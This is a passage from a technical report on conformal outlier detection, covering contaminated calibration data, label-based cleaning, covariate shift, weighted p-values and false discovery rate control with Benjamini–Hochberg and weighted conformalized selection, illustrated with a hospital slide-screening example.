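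The hidden outliers also reduce power. With a clean set, a new image that scored above all 96 inliers would have a p-value of 1/97. With the three outliers included, the same image has a p-value of 4/100 if it scores below all of them. At a cutoff of 0.02, the hospital would flag it only if it scored above at least two of the three.

The loss of power is worst when the p-value cutoff is low compared with the share of outliers hidden in the calibration data, as it often is under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH). Suppose the hospital calibrates on a week of unchecked slides, and the next week's slides contain outliers at the same rate. The two weeks are exchangeable, so every p-value has the same distribution as an inlier's. With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, BH will flag something in at most 10% of such weeks, however obvious the outliers are.

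Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out when contamination lowers the false alarm rate. If the calibration set contains n₀ inliers and n₁ hidden outliers, the false alarm rate at cutoff α is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (A − α),

where A is the expected share of the hidden outliers that score above the flagging threshold. In the example, A is 1 and the formula gives 0.05 − (3/97) × 0.95, which is the same 2.1%.

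Contamination therefore makes the test conservative whenever A exceeds α, which only requires a score somewhat better than chance. It can raise the false alarm rate slightly if the score makes the hidden outliers look more typical than the inliers. Because A cannot be negative, the rate is at most α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n is the size of the whole calibration set. This bound is 5.2% in the example.

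Araz and Spannowsky simulated a less extreme case, in which signal and background scores overlapped. With 5% contamination and a cutoff of 0.05, the false alarm rate fell to about 0.9%. They warn that the argument for conservative p-values can fail if outliers also enter the data used to train the score, because the score may then learn to rate similar outliers as ordinary.

### Cleaning with a few labels

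The hospital might try to clean the set by deleting the highest scores, but some of these belong to inliers. Suppose all 99 calibration images are clean and the hospital deletes the top three anyway. With a cutoff of 0.05, it will now flag any image that scores above the seventh-highest of the original scores, so its false alarm rate is 7%.

Bashari and colleagues instead use a limited number of labels, L:

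1. Find the L calibration images with the highest scores.
2. Ask an expert which of them are outliers.
3. Remove the confirmed outliers and keep the confirmed inliers.
4. Compute p-values from the remaining images in the usual way.

The false alarm rate is provably at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1) if the number of labels, L, is at most α(n + 1), where α is the cutoff and n is the number of calibration images. With 50 labels and a cutoff of 0.02, this condition requires at least 2,499 calibration images. Any outliers left in the calibration set usually lower the rate further.

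In one experiment, the false alarm rate stayed under control even with more labels than the theorem allows. If the labels are correct, the procedure never removes an inlier, so the limit of α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) still applies however many labels are used, which helps to explain the result.

They tested the method on three tabular data sets and six image data sets, with 50 labels each. The training data contained the same share of outliers as the calibration data. The table shows averages over the image data sets, where CIFAR-10 photographs were the inliers and the cutoff was 0.01. The last two columns give the increase in power compared with no cleaning.

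| Hidden outliers | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, top scores deleted | False alarms, 50 labels | Extra power, 50 labels | Extra power, perfectly clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% | 96% |

With few hidden outliers, 50 labels recovered nearly all the lost power. At 5% contamination there were more outliers to find, and on the tabular data the score also detected them less well because its training data contained more outliers. Using the labels on a random sample and discarding the rest of the set was useless at this cutoff, because 50 clean images can't give a p-value below 1/51.

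The method needs an expert who can recognise an outlier. The file's records may be enough to identify a slide from the wrong scanner, but an expert could miss a subtle staining fault. The theorem and experiments cover only the false alarm rate of single tests, not the false discovery rate (FDR).

Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, describe how a hospital could check images from several outside sources before accepting them. The hospital asks each source for a small sample, computes conformal p-values for the sample, and combines them to test whether the source's share of outliers exceeds a tolerance, such as 5%. One version counts the p-values above a fixed level, since a contaminated source will have too few of them. The hospital then uses BH to choose which sources to reject.

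This procedure limits the expected share of rejected sources that were actually within the tolerance. It gives no similar guarantee for accepted sources, and a badly contaminated source may be accepted if its sample is small.

### When legitimate inputs change

Suppose 80% of the calibration slides come from younger patients and 20% from older ones, whose slides tend to score higher. At its threshold, the hospital flags 2% of the younger patients' slides and 17% of the older patients', or 5% overall. The hospital then takes over a geriatric clinic, and the proportions reverse. Nothing is wrong with any of the slides, and the hospital still flags the same share of each group, but its overall false alarm rate rises to 14%.

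Statisticians call this a covariate shift. Araz and Spannowsky simulated one by increasing all the background scores by 25%, which raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 10%. They also found a shift in public data for testing particle searches, where the background in the mass range under test differed from the background used for calibration. Because of this difference, a standard analysis produced an apparent signal of about 46 standard deviations, far above the five at which physicists usually claim a discovery.

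The most direct remedy is a new calibration set of recent slides, but someone has to check them for hidden outliers. If only the mix of known groups has changed, the hospital can rank each slide within its own group. The p-values then stay valid however the mix changes, but each group needs enough calibration images. In another simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, background scores rose steadily across six groups. Ranking all the data together gave inliers an average p-value of 0.66 in the lowest group and 0.33 in the highest, while ranking within groups gave about 0.5 in each.

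### Weighted p-values

Weighting handles shifts that do not divide into clear groups, but it also changes the null hypothesis. The original null hypothesis is that an input comes from the calibration distribution, which makes every slide from the new patient mix an outlier. With weighted p-values, the null hypothesis is that the input comes from the current distribution of legitimate inputs.

The weight w(x) measures how common inputs like x are among legitimate inputs now, relative to how common they were during calibration. In the example, slides from younger patients have a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and slides from older patients have a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted p-value, which builds on work by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues from 2019, is

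p = (w(test) + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (w(test) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose three calibration slides come from younger patients and have scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fourth comes from an older patient and has a score of 0.6.

| New slide | Score | Ordinary p-value | Weighted p-value |
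|---|---|---|---|
| Older patient | 0.5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 8/8.75 = 0.91 |
| Older patient | 0.9 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/8.75 = 0.46 |
| Younger patient | 0.5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4.25/5 = 0.85 |
| Younger patient | 0.9 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.25/5 = 0.05 |

A score of 0.5 looks much less unusual after weighting, because slides like the one that scored 0.6 are now far more common.

The proof is a small change to the ranking argument. If we pool the new slide with the calibration slides and forget which one is new, each slide is equally likely to be the new one when there is no shift. Under a shift, that probability is proportional to the slide's weight, because a slide whose type has become four times as common is four times as likely to have come from the current distribution. The weighted p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all slides that score at least as high as the new one. An inlier's p-value is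 therefore at most α with probability at most α, if the weights are correct.

In the simulation with raised scores, weighting lowered the false alarm rate from about 10% to 4.5%. Araz and Spannowsky then added random errors to the weights, and the rate stayed close to its target.

### Deciding which changes are harmless

The weights are usually unknown, and a common way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and use its odds. If the new inputs include outliers, the classifier will learn to recognise them and give them high weights. Suppose 1,000 calibration slides have a total weight of 1,000, and the classifier gives a slide from an unfamiliar scanner a weight of 1,000. That slide's p-value can't be lower than 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, however high its score.

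A weight that fits every change therefore hides the outliers. AdaDetect, the method that learns from the test batch, trains a similar classifier but treats features that are more common in the new batch as evidence of an outlier, whereas weighting treats them as a harmless shift. The data alone can't show which interpretation is right, so someone has to decide which changes are harmless.

In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès make this choice explicit by letting the weights depend only on selected features. If the hospital selects age, the null hypothesis is that slides from patients of a given age look as they did during calibration, even if the mix of ages has changed. The hospital would calculate the weights from patient records, without using the images.

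It is harder to decide whether images from a new scanner should count as out-of-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025), a method for detecting out-of-distribution images with several classifiers, follows a convention in which only new classes count. Familiar classes with different lighting or image quality are in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. Under this convention, a new scanner would be harmless as long as the diseases stayed the same. But the blood-cell classifiers described at the start of this report lost at least a third of their macro-F1 score on images from other equipment, so a hospital that treated the new scanner's images as in-distribution would lose the warning it wanted. Li and colleagues argue that developers must choose deliberately between detecting such shifts and building models that tolerate them, and note that tolerance may be preferable in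 many applications when the shift is mild.

Weighting also needs overlap between the old and new inputs. If the calibration set contains no slides from children, no choice of weights can show what is normal for a child. Hennhöfer and colleagues note this limit and add that estimated weights lose the exact guarantee. Araz and Spannowsky recommend estimating the weights on data separate from both the calibration and test inputs, and caution that weights learned from the region under test can absorb part of a real signal.

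### Why weighting can break the FDR guarantee

BH controls the FDR for ordinary conformal p-values because they are positively dependent (PRDS). Jin and Candès proved that weighted p-values need not have this property.

The reason is that the number of heavily weighted images in the calibration set varies by chance, and this number can move two p-values in opposite directions. Suppose there are 20 calibration images. Nineteen have a weight of 1, and one has a weight of 10. Two new images, A and B, also have a weight of 1. Image A scores below the heavy image and has nine light images above it. Image B scores above the heavy image and has one light image above it. Their p-values are

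A: (1 + 9 + 10)/30 = 0.67 and B: (1 + 1)/30 = 0.067.

Now replace a light image that scores below both with another heavy image that scores between them. The p-values become

A: (1 + 9 + 20)/39 = 0.77 and B: (1 + 1)/39 = 0.051.

The extra weight raises the p-value for A, but it lowers the p-value for B because there it only adds to the total. A high p-value for A can therefore indicate a low one for B.

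### Weighted conformalized selection

Jin and Candès restored FDR control with a procedure called weighted conformalized selection. It applies the idea of conditional calibration, the method that Liang and colleagues use with labelled outliers, to weighted p-values. In a batch of m images with a target of α, image i again becomes a candidate if its p-value is at most αRᵢ/m, where Rᵢ is the number of images BH would flag if image i had a p-value of 0 and counted as part of the calibration set. The procedure then thins out the candidates:

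1. Draw a random number ξᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate.
2. Find the largest r for which at least r candidates have ξᵢRᵢ at or below r, and flag those candidates.

Like conditional calibration, the procedure does not need PRDS. If the weights are correct, the FDR is at most π₀α, where π₀ is the share of inliers in the batch. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) gives another procedure based on conditional calibration that keeps the FDR at or below α under covariate shift.

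Errors in the estimated weights raise the limit on the FDR. If the hospital estimates the weights from separate data and every estimate is within a factor γ of the true weight, the FDR is at most about γ²α. For example, with weights accurate to within 10% and a target α of 0.1, the FDR is guaranteed to be about 0.12 or less.

The new procedure usually gave the same results as BH. Jin and Candès applied both to records of a bank's marketing calls, treating successful calls as outliers and using a test set skewed toward older and married customers. The results differed on at most five of about 3,700 records. BH also stayed within its target in all their experiments, so it remained unclear whether it could ever exceed that target.

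### How far BH can miss its target

Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proved that BH on weighted p-values can exceed its target FDR. One counterexample has 80 calibration points, eight tests and a target of 0.1. The largest weight is 137 times the smallest, so one heavy point can outweigh all the light points combined. The FDR is 0.1136, which Lim verified with exact arithmetic.

This example is a conformal selection problem, so a false discovery is a selected candidate whose outcome is below the threshold. Several good candidates share the same threshold and the same p-value, which lies close to one of BH's limits. The excess arises as follows:

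1. By chance, the calibration set contains fewer heavy points than expected.
2. This lowers the p-values of the bad candidates, so false selections become more likely.
3. It also lowers the p-value that the good candidates share, which drops below BH's limit.
4. BH selects all the good candidates at once and therefore raises its cutoff, just when the bad candidates have unusually low p-values.

When the calibration set contains more heavy points than expected, the good candidates' p-values stay above the limit and BH keeps a lower cutoff. This reduces false selections, but by too little to offset the excess in the other cases.

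Lim also limited the size of the excess. Let n be the number of calibration points, m the number of tests, α the target FDR (q in Lim's notation), and B the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If B is at most n, the relative excess, FDR/α − 1, is at most

B/n + 1.612 × √((1 + B/n)x) + 2.7726 × (2 + (1 + B/n)α/3) × x, where x = Bm/(nα).

When x is small, the square-root term dominates, so the excess is of order √(Bm/(nα)). In a simplified model, Lim constructed selection problems whose excess also grows at this rate, but the constant is about 30 times smaller at a target of 0.1.

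A user can make BH safe by running it at a lower level α′, chosen so that α′ × (1 + the bound calculated at α′) is at most α. The bound has to use α′ because it grows as the level falls. With 100,000 calibration points, 100 tests, B = 2 and a target of 0.1, α′ is about 0.07. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows any dependence, would require a level of 0.019.

The bound is too loose for most hospitals. With 1,000 calibration slides, 1,000 new slides and the weights of 0.25 and 4 from the earlier example, x is 160, which makes the bound useless. Lim's numerical searches suggest that the actual excess is much smaller. Whenever B was at most a tenth of n, the relative excess was below 0.17 × √(Bm/(nα)), and the FDR never exceeded 1.52 times the target in any case searched. These figures come from the worst cases the searches found, so they are not guaranteed limits.

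Outlier detection seems to be safer than selection. In Lim's simplified model, the square-root effect can't raise the FDR above its target when B/n is small enough. BH can still exceed the target slightly, even in a batch with no outliers. In an example with five calibration points, two tests and a target of 0.8, the FDR is 0.80021. For a fixed number of tests, the excess in a batch with no outliers is at most of order B/n. A hospital that wants an exact guarantee can use weighted conformalized selection, which usually flags nearly the same images.

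### When a few images carry most of the weight

Uneven weights also reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. The effective sample size, a measure that Leslie Kish proposed in 1965, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 800 slides have a weight of 0.25 and 200 have a weight of 4, the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. The hospital's 1,000 weighted calibration slides are about as informative as 308 unweighted ones.

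The smallest possible p-value depends on the new slide's weight. A slide from an older patient that scores above the whole calibration set has a weighted p-value of 4/1,004, or 0.004, four times the ordinary minimum. If all the outliers in a batch of 1,000 came from older patients, BH with a target of 0.1 would flag either no slides or at least 40. With ordinary p-values, it could flag as few as 10. For a slide from a younger patient, the minimum p-value is 0.00025.

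Randomised p-values remove the minimum, but heavy weights make them noisier. The older patient's slide would get a random value between 0 and 0.004, so an unlucky draw could hide an obvious outlier. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore extended kernel smoothing to weighted data. The p-value of a test score s is

p = (sum over i of wᵢ × [1 − Φ((s − sᵢ)/h)]) / (sum of the weights wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration point i, and sᵢ, h and Φ are as in the unweighted formula. Like the unweighted version, this p-value has no minimum and no finite-sample guarantee. Its validity for large calibration sets also requires the estimated weights to approach the true ones.

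They compared the three kinds of weighted p-value on nine public data sets, with 20 random splits of each. All three used weighted conformalized selection with a target of 0.1, although the proof for that method does not cover the kernel version. The table shows the average results.

| Data set | Calibration points | Power, ordinary weighted | Power, randomised weighted | Power, kernel weighted | FDR, kernel weighted |
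|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 10% | 42% | 7.8% |
| Ionosphere | 112 | 0% | 8% | 14% | 4.7% |
| WDBC | 178 | 0% | 9% | 35% | 9.5% |
| Breast | 222 | 0% | 4% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Vowels (speech) | 703 | 0% | 1% | 12% | 3.5% |
| Cardio (fetal heart monitoring) | 827 | 2% | 3% | 9% | 3.5% |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Satellite | 2,199 | 25% | 26% | 28% | 11.2% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 3.7% |

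Kernel smoothing had the highest power on every data set except Musk, where all three methods detected every outlier. The loss of power from weighting was clearest on WDBC. Compared with the unweighted results in the section on small calibration sets, weighting lowered the power of ordinary p-values on WDBC from 28% to zero and that of randomised p-values from 44% to 9%, but lowered the power of kernel smoothing by only four percentage points.

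Hennhöfer and Preisach split each data set at random, so the legitimate test points had not shifted and did not need weights. The experiment measures how much power unnecessary weighting loses, but it can't show whether kernel smoothing controls false discoveries under a real shift. Hennhöfer and colleagues created a shift in the Shuttle data, and weighted conformalized selection brought the FDR back under control. That experiment used rank-based p-values and a much larger data set than the small medical ones, where kernel smoothing could help most.
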